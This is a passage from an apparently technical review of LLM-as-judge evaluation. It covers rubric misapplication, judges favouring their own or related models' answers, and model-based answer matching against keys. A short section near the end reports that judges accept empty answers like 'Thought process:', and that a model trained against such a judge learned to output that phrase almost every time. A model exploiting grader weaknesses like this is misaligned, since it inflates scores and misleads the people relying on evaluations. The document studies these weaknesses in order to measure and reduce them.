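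When the lawyers scored two documents on the same rubric item, they gave both the same points about three quarters of the time, so most items did little to separate good work from better work. GPT-5.4's deductions then cancelled out the remaining differences. On average it gave intermediate, good and excellent documents 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, but it deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent documents last. Without the deductions, the excellent documents had a higher average than the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37% with them. The longer documents may have given the judge more places to find fault.

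These results support using pairwise choice to rank similar pieces of work, as long as the evaluator checks for length bias. A rubric is more useful to someone who needs to know what is wrong with a document, because a preference for one document over another doesn't identify specific faults, such as a missing clause.

### Errors in writing a rubric and in applying it

A rubric can give bad scores because its items are poorly chosen or because the judge applies them wrongly. To find out which, an evaluator can have people apply the same rubric to the same outputs. If the people and the judge disagree about whether an output meets an item, one side has probably misapplied it. If they agree on every item but the total still ranks poor work above good work, the rubric is at fault. In the legal study, lawyers who applied the rubrics by hand recovered the intended order only 54.2% of the time,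 so a better model judge alone would not have fixed the scores.

Models often write rubrics too, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes common faults in these rubrics. A model may add requirements that the task never stated, which lowers the score of an agent that did everything the user asked. It may also write overlapping items. For example, if an agent books the wrong flight, separate items for the flight, the departure time and the price could penalise that one mistake three times. A model that writes and applies the rubric in one step also tends to fit the items to what the agent did. The remedy is to write the rubric from the task alone, before the judge sees the agent's work.

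Judges often misapply a rubric by reading an item too loosely. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues identified three ways in which judges wrongly accepted an item. In 36.0% of these cases, the item had several parts and the output met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the output implied but never stated. In 29.4%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions were the same for weak and strong judges, though the two groups may not have made such errors equally often.

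Recent models still make such errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an item that required a coding agent to combine similar tests into one. GPT-5.4 marked the item as met because it identified some combined tests but missed other repetitive ones. Judges can also apply an item too strictly. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described the right safeguard because the answer didn't explicitly call it necessary.

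Splitting an item with several parts into separate items should prevent some of these errors, and a program can check some items in place of the judge. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges consistently had trouble with items about the structure of an answer, and suggests checking those with rule-based code. GPT-4o, for instance, was right on only 61.3% of items about the order in which things should appear.

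A rubric's wording sometimes causes the judge's error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined graded rubrics whose top level used absolute terms, such as "Entirely accurate". On one dataset, JEV seldom gave the top level for factuality, although human raters often did. On another, JEV made five confident errors in which all five judges gave the top level for coherence, while the human label was one level lower. Stating how many errors a level allows might reduce such differences, but the study didn't test new wording.

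## Do model judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is the extra favour a judge gives its own output over an equally good output from another model. A judge that chooses its own answer in 70% of comparisons may not be biased, because its answer may have been better in those comparisons. Researchers have measured self-preference in several ways, and their results range from a strong bias to none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies decide that two outputs are equally good.

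### Recognising a text and preferring it

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether language models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, both unlabelled. In one task it had to choose the better summary, and in another it had to identify the one it had written. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities that the model gave its own summary.

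GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have raised both scores.

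A bigger difficulty was telling favouritism apart from a real difference in quality. The first version of the paper had no human ratings of the summaries, so it inferred favouritism indirectly, from the judges' scores. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's, the scores add up to 1.3, whereas the scores of two judges that agreed would add up to 1. But the total can exceed 1 without favouritism. If GPT-4's summary is better in 60% of pairs, and GPT-4 can tell which is better while GPT-3.5 only guesses, they give their own summaries 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1.

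For the published version, Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 human judgements. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly than people did, so quality probably doesn't explain all of its preference. Because this comparison uses averages, it doesn't show whether GPT-4 chose its own summary in cases where it was the worse one.

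A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of eight model judges with those of people. The judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own text tends to be predictable to that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

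### Votes for wrong answers

Mathematics, code and factual questions allow a stricter test, because an answer key or unit tests can show which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The questions came from MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), MMLU and MBPP+, a version of the MBPP coding exercises with more tests. They measured bias only on pairs in which exactly one answer was right. A judge's vote for itself counted as legitimate if its own answer was right and harmful if the opponent's was.

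Most of the strongest judges' votes for themselves were legitimate. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were legitimate, as were 95.2% of the strongest Llama model's. On the other two tests, both models scored between 81% and 89%. But when Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

Both sets of figures can be true of the same judge. Suppose it judges 100 such pairs and its own answer is right in 95. It votes for its own answer in 93 of those 95 pairs and in four of the other five. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself (96%) are legitimate, but it has also voted for 80% of its own wrong answers.

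Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tests. But on MATH500 and MMLU they were more likely to back their own answer when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. A simpler possibility is that a judge that got a question wrong can't recognise the right answer. If it made an algebra mistake and got 14 when the answer is 12, it may repeat the mistake while judging and choose 14. It might also choose 14 if another model had written it.

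### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They define a judge's bias as the share of votes it gives itself minus Acc, the share of pairs in which its own answer really is better. The bias then has two parts:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × (vote share for its own losing answers) − Acc × (vote share against its own winning answers)

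The first part is credit that the judge's answers didn't earn, and the second is credit they earned but didn't get. Suppose Acc is 0.6 and the judge gives 0.40 of its votes to its own losing answers and withholds 0.10 from its own winning ones. The bias is 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. In other words, the judge votes for itself 70% of the time and deserves 60%. (This is the earlier formula for an observed score with the true accuracy subtracted, where f is 0.40 and r is 0.10.)

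The two parts can cancel, so a judge with no overall bias may still vote for many of its own losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the vote share for losing answers. That share alone doesn't measure self-preference, because a judge that chose at random would have a share of 0.50.

The control keeps the question and the opponent's winning answer but replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer. If the judge votes for this replacement 36% of the time, compared with 40% for its own losing answer, the excess is 4 percentage points. In the example, self-preference would then add 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 to the bias, and ordinary misjudgement would account for the other 0.144 of unearned credit.

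Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including the one on summaries and the one on questions with answer keys. The table shows some of the results. AlpacaEval consists of everyday requests, and XSum is one of the two sets of news articles.

| Judge | Test | Losing answers | Vote share for its own | Excess over stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
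| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH500 | 106 | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The apparent bias of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics vanished, since it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often than for its own. Gemma 2 9B showed no excess on any of the three tests with right answers but kept more than half of its apparent bias on AlpacaEval. (The figure of 54.1% for Qwen2.5 72B is lower than the 86% that Chen and colleagues found on the same test, probably because one study averaged vote probabilities and the other counted verdicts.)

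The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure of 89.6% differently. In the abstract, it seems to be the share of self-preference covered by the findings that remained statistically significant, while in the introduction it is the share that uncertainty accounts for. The results tables support the introduction. Across the 50 results outside the two sets of news summaries, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the judge's vote share for its own losing answers.

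That average includes reductions of more than 100%, such as the one for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, so it doesn't mean that every judge keeps a tenth of its apparent bias. After the control, 28 of the 54 results still showed a statistically significant excess. In those 28, the control removed about 75% of the apparent bias on average.

"Uncertainty" is also an imprecise name for what the control removes. The control subtracts the effect of anything that would lead the judge to prefer a stand-in, including a confident tone or wording similar to the judge's own.

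The stand-ins aren't perfect matches either. The control requires only that both answers lose to the same opponent, so one may lose by more than the other. GPT-4's stand-ins on XSum came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which would hide some self-preference. On AlpacaEval, where three model judges supplied the oracle labels, the mismatch could exaggerate self-preference, because even a fair judge would prefer Gemma's losing answers if they were better than the stand-ins.

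A stricter comparison used only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so only the working and wording differed. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, Qwen2.5 32B still favoured its own version by 11.8 points, Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. Seven of the other eight judges had negative averages, and the eighth's was almost exactly zero or below. This is good evidence that a few judges favour their own text and that most of those tested don't.

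The excess also grew with size in the Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU it was 2.8 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.3 for 7 billion, 12.9 for 14 billion, 17.1 for 32 billion and 19.3 for 72 billion. A stronger model has fewer losing answers, which limits the effect on its overall vote share. If a judge's answer is better in 95% of pairs, an excess of 20 points on the remaining 5% adds only one point to that share.

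### Judging without names, and with them

A judge may react to how a text is written or to a statement about who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 sentences describing possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story. Each model chose 20 sentences and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria.

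Every model chose from the same sentences, so wording couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. They also left out two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. After these changes, judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

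When the same analysis included all ten judges, they favoured their own selections by an average of 0.18 points, a statistically significant effect. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers let its size vary between judges. That variation was large, with an estimated spread of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. An average near zero can therefore include some judges that favour their own selections and others that mark them down.

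In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection as the judge's own or as another language model's, and half of these labels were false. The researchers used selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and all ten judges showed this effect. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

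The actual source of the selection had no significant effect in this experiment. That isn't independent evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own unlabelled scores, which would have hidden any favouritism in those scores.

Panickssery and colleagues found a less consistent label effect in 2024. When they swapped the labels on XSum summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name, but the swap made no clear difference on the other set of articles or for Llama 2. A model's reputation may also influence a judge that sees its name. Chae and colleagues' labels avoid this problem because they don't name any model.

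The effect also appeared with ordinary text. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A label can therefore change a judge's standards without raising every score.

### Twenty judges and equally good answers

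*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for self-preference among answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

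Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own both times. For a baseline, they paired equally good answers from other models, designated one in each pair, and counted how often the judge chose that one both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

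Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. A model's ability to judge answers made little difference to its bias. Thirteen models picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four marked their own answers down by more than 8, and three fell in between. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the earlier DeepSeek-V3-0324 both picked the better answer 82% of the time, but their biases were 22.6 and 2.4 points.

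Some judges appeared neutral only because their choices were inconsistent. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of almost zero because it hardly ever chose the same answer when the order of the two was swapped. It also picked the better answer in only 51% of the pairs where one was clearly better.

The baseline corrects for such inconsistency but not for a judge's preference for certain kinds of answer, although Yang and colleagues suggest it does both. Suppose a judge favours long answers and also writes them. That preference averages out in the baseline pairs, where the designated answer is sometimes the longer one and sometimes the shorter, but it usually helps the judge's own answer when that is in the pair. Subtracting the baseline rate leaves this advantage in the result, so it is counted as self-preference.

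Whether two answers are classed as "equally good" also depends on the accuracy of the two scoring models. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap permitted between "equally good" answers. In a test on difficult cases, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the decisions to class a pair as equal or unequal. A model whose answers are slightly better than their scores indicate would therefore appear to favour itself.

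### Why the studies disagree

The studies compare a judge's own output with different things, so their figures aren't estimates of the same quantity.

| Study | What the judge's own output is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A right answer, when its own is wrong | Qwen2.5 72B votes for itself up to 86% of the time |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Another model's losing answer | Significant excess in 28 of 54 results |
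| Yang and colleagues | An answer that two model judges scored about the same | 8 of 20 judges favour themselves, 9 do the opposite |
| Chae and colleagues, no labels | Other selections, adjusted for quality and strictness | Average close to zero |
| Chae and colleagues, labels | The same selection under another label | "Own" label adds 0.43 points out of 7 |

The first two rows differ because only one study subtracts the judge's ordinary mistakes. A benchmark user may care about the figure without that subtraction, since a judge that favours its own wrong answers gives its model unearned points whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the reason. If the judge can't solve the questions, it will also misjudge other models' answers, and hiding which answers it wrote won't help.

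The unlabelled result from Chae and colleagues is compatible with the large biases that Yang and colleagues found, because it is an average over ten judges, and opposite biases cancel out. The task also removed differences in wording, so judges had little chance to recognise their own text or favour familiar phrasing. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should still have led judges to favour their own choices. That is possible, but a set of sentences that someone else wrote is a weak test of whether a judge favours its own prose.

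After these controls, there is still evidence that some judges favour their own text on some tasks, occasionally by 20 points or more. No single correction would suit every judge. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is consistent with self-preference, but a general preference for model-written text could produce the same result.

### Favour for related models

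A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train one model on answers written by another. If GPT-4o supplied the answers and later serves as the judge, it may reward habits that the new model copied from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They say it can arise when the judge and the model that supplied the training data are the same, when one was developed from the other, or when both belong to the same family.

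Their main experiment covers the first case. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged these "students" against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The preference leakage score measures how much better student models do when their own teacher judges them. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this percentage over the two judges and their students.

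| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the students were equally good, a score of 27.9% would mean that each judge gave its own student a win rate of about 64%, which would be enough to reorder many leaderboards. The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the judge and was largest in the smallest students.

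Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows almost no leakage towards their own students. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write in similar ways, so each rates the other's student about as highly as its own. Differences in judging ability could also contribute. Suppose GPT-4o's student gives a better answer than Gemini's 70% of the time, and GPT-4o always picks the better answer while Gemini picks at random. The leakage score would be about 21% without any favouritism, for the same reason that two models' scores for their own summaries can add up to more than 1.

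Li and colleagues report that the judges were poor at recognising their student models' answers. If so, the judges probably favour those answers because of shared style or wording, which is closer to the explanation Wataoka and colleagues proposed than to one based on recognition.

The evidence that judges favour other models from their own family is weaker. Yang and colleagues say they couldn't fully separate this bias from self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without stand-ins from the judge's own family, and the results hardly changed. If judges had strongly favoured those models' losing answers, removing them should have made the excess noticeably larger.

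### How well the remedies work

Leaving out authors' names takes little effort and removes the direct effect of labels. It matters most where a system's design reveals who wrote an answer, as when a model reviews and revises its own draft. But the studies by Chen and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all used unnamed answers, so the favour they measured remains even when names are left out.

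Paraphrasing goes further by disguising the author's style. Roytburg and colleagues describe a study by Mahbub and Feng that replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to reading questions. When Roytburg's team applied their own control to that set-up, two of the three judges showed no excess over stand-ins even before paraphrasing. Only Llama 4 Scout showed a real excess, of 6.5 points. Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time, but its excess was −6.5 points. Lowering such a judge's vote for itself by paraphrasing wouldn't cure self-preference. Paraphrasing may also introduce mistakes, and if the judge paraphrases the answers itself, they all become more familiar to it.

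Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and even less often when they were models trained to reason at length. The next table shows results with the control applied to ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each cell gives the excess in points, first without reasoning and then with it.

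| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7, −7.3 | 0.3, −12.2 | 1.0, 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8, 4.4 | 23.3, 9.7 | 9.0, 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4, 18.9 | 10.3, −4.8 | 6.6, 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8, 18.4 | 12.9, 10.3 | 6.9, 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4, 8.3 | 17.1, 10.3 | 0.5, 2.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence for reasoning limited, but their figures are more favourable than that. With reasoning, the excess fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of five on MBPP+. It rose for three on MATH500, although the Qwen models' figures without reasoning are each based on fewer than 30 losing answers. The comparison is also rough because the two conditions used different numbers of answers.

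On open-ended requests, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made self-preference slightly worse. They had more success with a prompt that made the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the bias of the other three must have fallen by less than 20% on average.

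The most direct remedy is to use an unrelated judge, because a model can't favour its own answers if it never judges them. A leaderboard that includes the judge's own model therefore needs another judge for at least those comparisons. Preference leakage is harder to check for, since most developers don't disclose which models supplied their training data. An evaluator can look for signs of it by scoring the same answers with judges from two companies and seeing whether each company's models do better with their own judge. A difference could also arise because one judge is more accurate, so the evaluator needs oracle labels for some of the answers to tell which judge is wrong. Even judges with no known connection can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove a verdict is right.

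## Using a model only to compare an answer with the key

Exact match rejects many right answers because of how they are written, and a model judge without a key has to work out the answer itself. A method between the two, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, uses a key written by people. The model under test answers in its own words, and a second model decides only whether that answer means the same as the key. The method still needs a model grader, but checking an answer against a key is a much narrower task than judging whether the answer is good.

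Suppose a model finishes the recipe question with "The cook still needs half a cup", and the key is "0.5". A rule that takes the last number in the answer finds no number and rejects the answer. A matching model reads the question, the key and the answer, and only has to check whether half a cup is 0.5 cups. It could also accept "eight tablespoons", because the question shows that the key is in cups. A judge without the key would first have to subtract a quarter from three quarters, and a judge grading quality would also have to decide how much credit to give for clear working.

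Answer matching suits questions that have one right answer and many ways of wording it. When a question has many right answers, checking a response directly can be easier than comparing it with a key. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a network with a certain shortest distance between two points. Many networks would be right, so comparing responses with a single key would reject most of them, but a program could check any response by measuring the distance. Translations, summaries, proofs and code also have too many good versions for one key.

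### How much a correct key helps

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested model judges with and without a key. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the three reached no clear verdict.

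Five of the models then marked the same answers with no key, with a key they had written themselves, and with a key written by people. The table shows how closely three of these judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when they marked one answer at a time. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No key | Judge's own key | Human key |
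|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a key, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. A human key raised every judge's agreement with people, and Qwen 2.5 7B with a human key agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one. A judge's own key helped much less on these questions, presumably because it repeated the judge's mistake.

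Comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between easy and hard questions. This may be why GPT-4o with a human key appears to do better on the questions it got wrong. The human markers also saw the key, so some of the extra agreement comes from people and judges relying on the same document, and an error in the key would have misled both.

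The researchers also edited the human-written keys to give a wrong answer while otherwise looking the same. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with the correct key, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with the wrong one. With a key from an unrelated question, it was 0.50. Judges seem able to ignore an obviously irrelevant key, but a plausible wrong key leads them to reject right answers. Occasionally a judge detected the mistake and overruled the key, which helps when the key is wrong but also means that judges don't always follow a key when told to.

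A model can write the key if a person checks it. With GPT-4o answers that people had verified, kappa was 0.61, and the margins of error overlap with those for the human keys. The check is necessary because model-written keys can contain many errors. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of the GPT-4 keys that came with MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

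### How closely matching tracks human grading

Chandak and colleagues compared several graders with the rule-based library Math-Verify on the hardest problems in MATH. Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, agreed almost perfectly with Math-Verify when given the key (0.97 on Scott's pi). DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the key but only 0.72 without it. Math-Verify, though generally good, rejects some correct answers, and these scores don't measure whether the models corrected those mistakes.

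The harder test used questions whose answers are in ordinary language. Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by comparing them with the key, often with the help of a calculator or a web search. The analysis covered only the questions with a single answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these, the larger matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3 4B came close. Strong models that judged without the key did much worse, and more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

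Matching cost no more than a multiple-choice test in this study, because models wrote longer answers when given options, and the extra text cost more than the matching did. Model rankings changed little whichever of three models did the matching. Chandak and colleagues caution that older models were poor at the task, so results from 2023 and earlier are of little use for judging matching now.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested a wider range of models, asking 54 of them to compare 1,994 answers with a key. Most of the answers came from systems that look up documents before replying, and three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 models achieved. A judge that marked every answer 0.3 points too low could still pass that test, so they then measured kappa between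 each model and each person.

The three people had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.813 with them, Llama 3 70B 0.811 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.768. Larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 405B (0.790) was slightly behind Llama 3.1 70B (0.798). Han and colleagues place 27 models in their top tier because their agreement was no more than one standard deviation below the human average. That standard deviation is based on only three pairs of people, and the tier would have 18 or 33 models under other cut-offs the researchers tried. It is still fair to conclude that many ordinary models can compare an answer with a key about as consistently as trained people do.

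### Opposite errors

High average agreement can hide a tendency to err in one direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, while models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Their clearest comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the example of a rule that rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3. The rule's error rates on MATH-500, reported earlier, were 10.4% for false rejects and zero for false accepts, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

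The model was worse in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect matching that Chandak and colleagues found on similar problems. The two studies used different models and prompts, either of which could explain the difference. An evaluator can't assume that one matching model is accurate because another was.

The pattern has exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Researchers had made the wrong answers in that test by altering right ones, so these may have been easier to spot than a model's real mistakes. Rules can also be too lenient. One in Xin's audit accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. Whether a scorer is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks as well as on whether it is a program or a model.

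Some false accepts are easy to trigger on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave model judges only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening, such as "Thought process:", as the answer. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When researchers trained a model using a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

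This pressure is weaker when a benchmark's scores aren't used for training, but a model may still learn habits elsewhere that happen to make the matcher more likely to accept its answers. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could gain points by being vague or by giving several answers at once. They suggest also publishing a multiple-choice score, so that readers would be suspicious of a model that does well only under the matcher. Evaluators could also have a program reject any response that contains no answer before it reaches the matcher.

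### A return to exact match

Using a model to compare answers with the key can make scoring worse where a rule already works. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models in six languages. One of its three benchmarks was MMMLU, a translation of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. The models had to give the letter of an option and a brief explanation. A judge model, M-Prometheus-14B, had the key and scored each response from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct.

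In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the judge marked 66.0% of the MMMLU responses correct, while human reviewers marked only 37.9% correct. The judge accepted about 47% of the responses that the reviewers considered wrong. In 55 cases, it accepted a response that had chosen the wrong option. It may have given more weight to a persuasive explanation than to the letter chosen.

Yeom and colleagues returned to using a rule to match the answer letter, which identified the same chosen option as the reviewers in 98.1% of cases. The rule still produced scores 13.7 points higher than the reviewers' scores, mainly because the reviewers also rejected correct letters with wrong explanations. Exact match is therefore the better scorer here only if the goal is to score the letter alone.

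The choice changed one of the study's main results. Under exact match, models scored 19.8 points higher on questions in English than on the same questions in Hindi. The judge would have reduced that gap to 3.8 points. If its error rates had been the same in both languages, the gap would have been about 10 points, so the judge was probably more lenient with answers to the Hindi questions.

On the two benchmarks with free-text answers, the same judge was too strict, and the share of responses it marked correct was 5.7 and 7.7 points lower than the reviewers' share. Checking it on only one kind of question would have been misleading about its errors on the other.

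### Combining a rule with a model

Many evaluators use both a rule and a model. They usually run the rule first and send only the answers it rejects to the model, which saves money because the model reads fewer answers. StudyBench is one example. The alternative is to have the model check every answer and treat its verdict as final.

The first scheme can correct the rule's false rejects but not its false accepts, and it adds false accepts from the model grader, which rechecks every wrong answer that the rule correctly rejected. The table applies the error rates from Cai and colleagues to two models whose true accuracy is 80% and 50%. The figures for the combined scheme are based on the assumption that the grader rejects 16.2% of the right answers that the rule missed, the same rate as for right answers in general.

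| Scorer | False rejects (r) | False accepts (f) | Score at 80% | Score at 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.4% | 0% | 71.7% | 44.8% | 26.9 points |
| Model on everything | 16.2% | 33.6% | 73.8% | 58.7% | 15.1 points |
| Rule, then model on rejects | 1.7% | 33.6% | 85.4% | 66.0% | 19.4 points |

The true gap is 30 points, and the rule alone comes closest to it. Adding the model nearly eliminates false rejects but makes the two models harder to tell apart. If the rule never accepts a wrong answer, a second stage widens the gap only when

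f₂ < r₁(1 − r₂)

where r₁ is the rule's false-reject rate and r₂ and f₂ are the model's error rates. With the rates above, the model would have to accept fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. A good matcher can probably do that, and where rules reject half of the right answers, as on some science questions, even a mediocre one may be an improvement.

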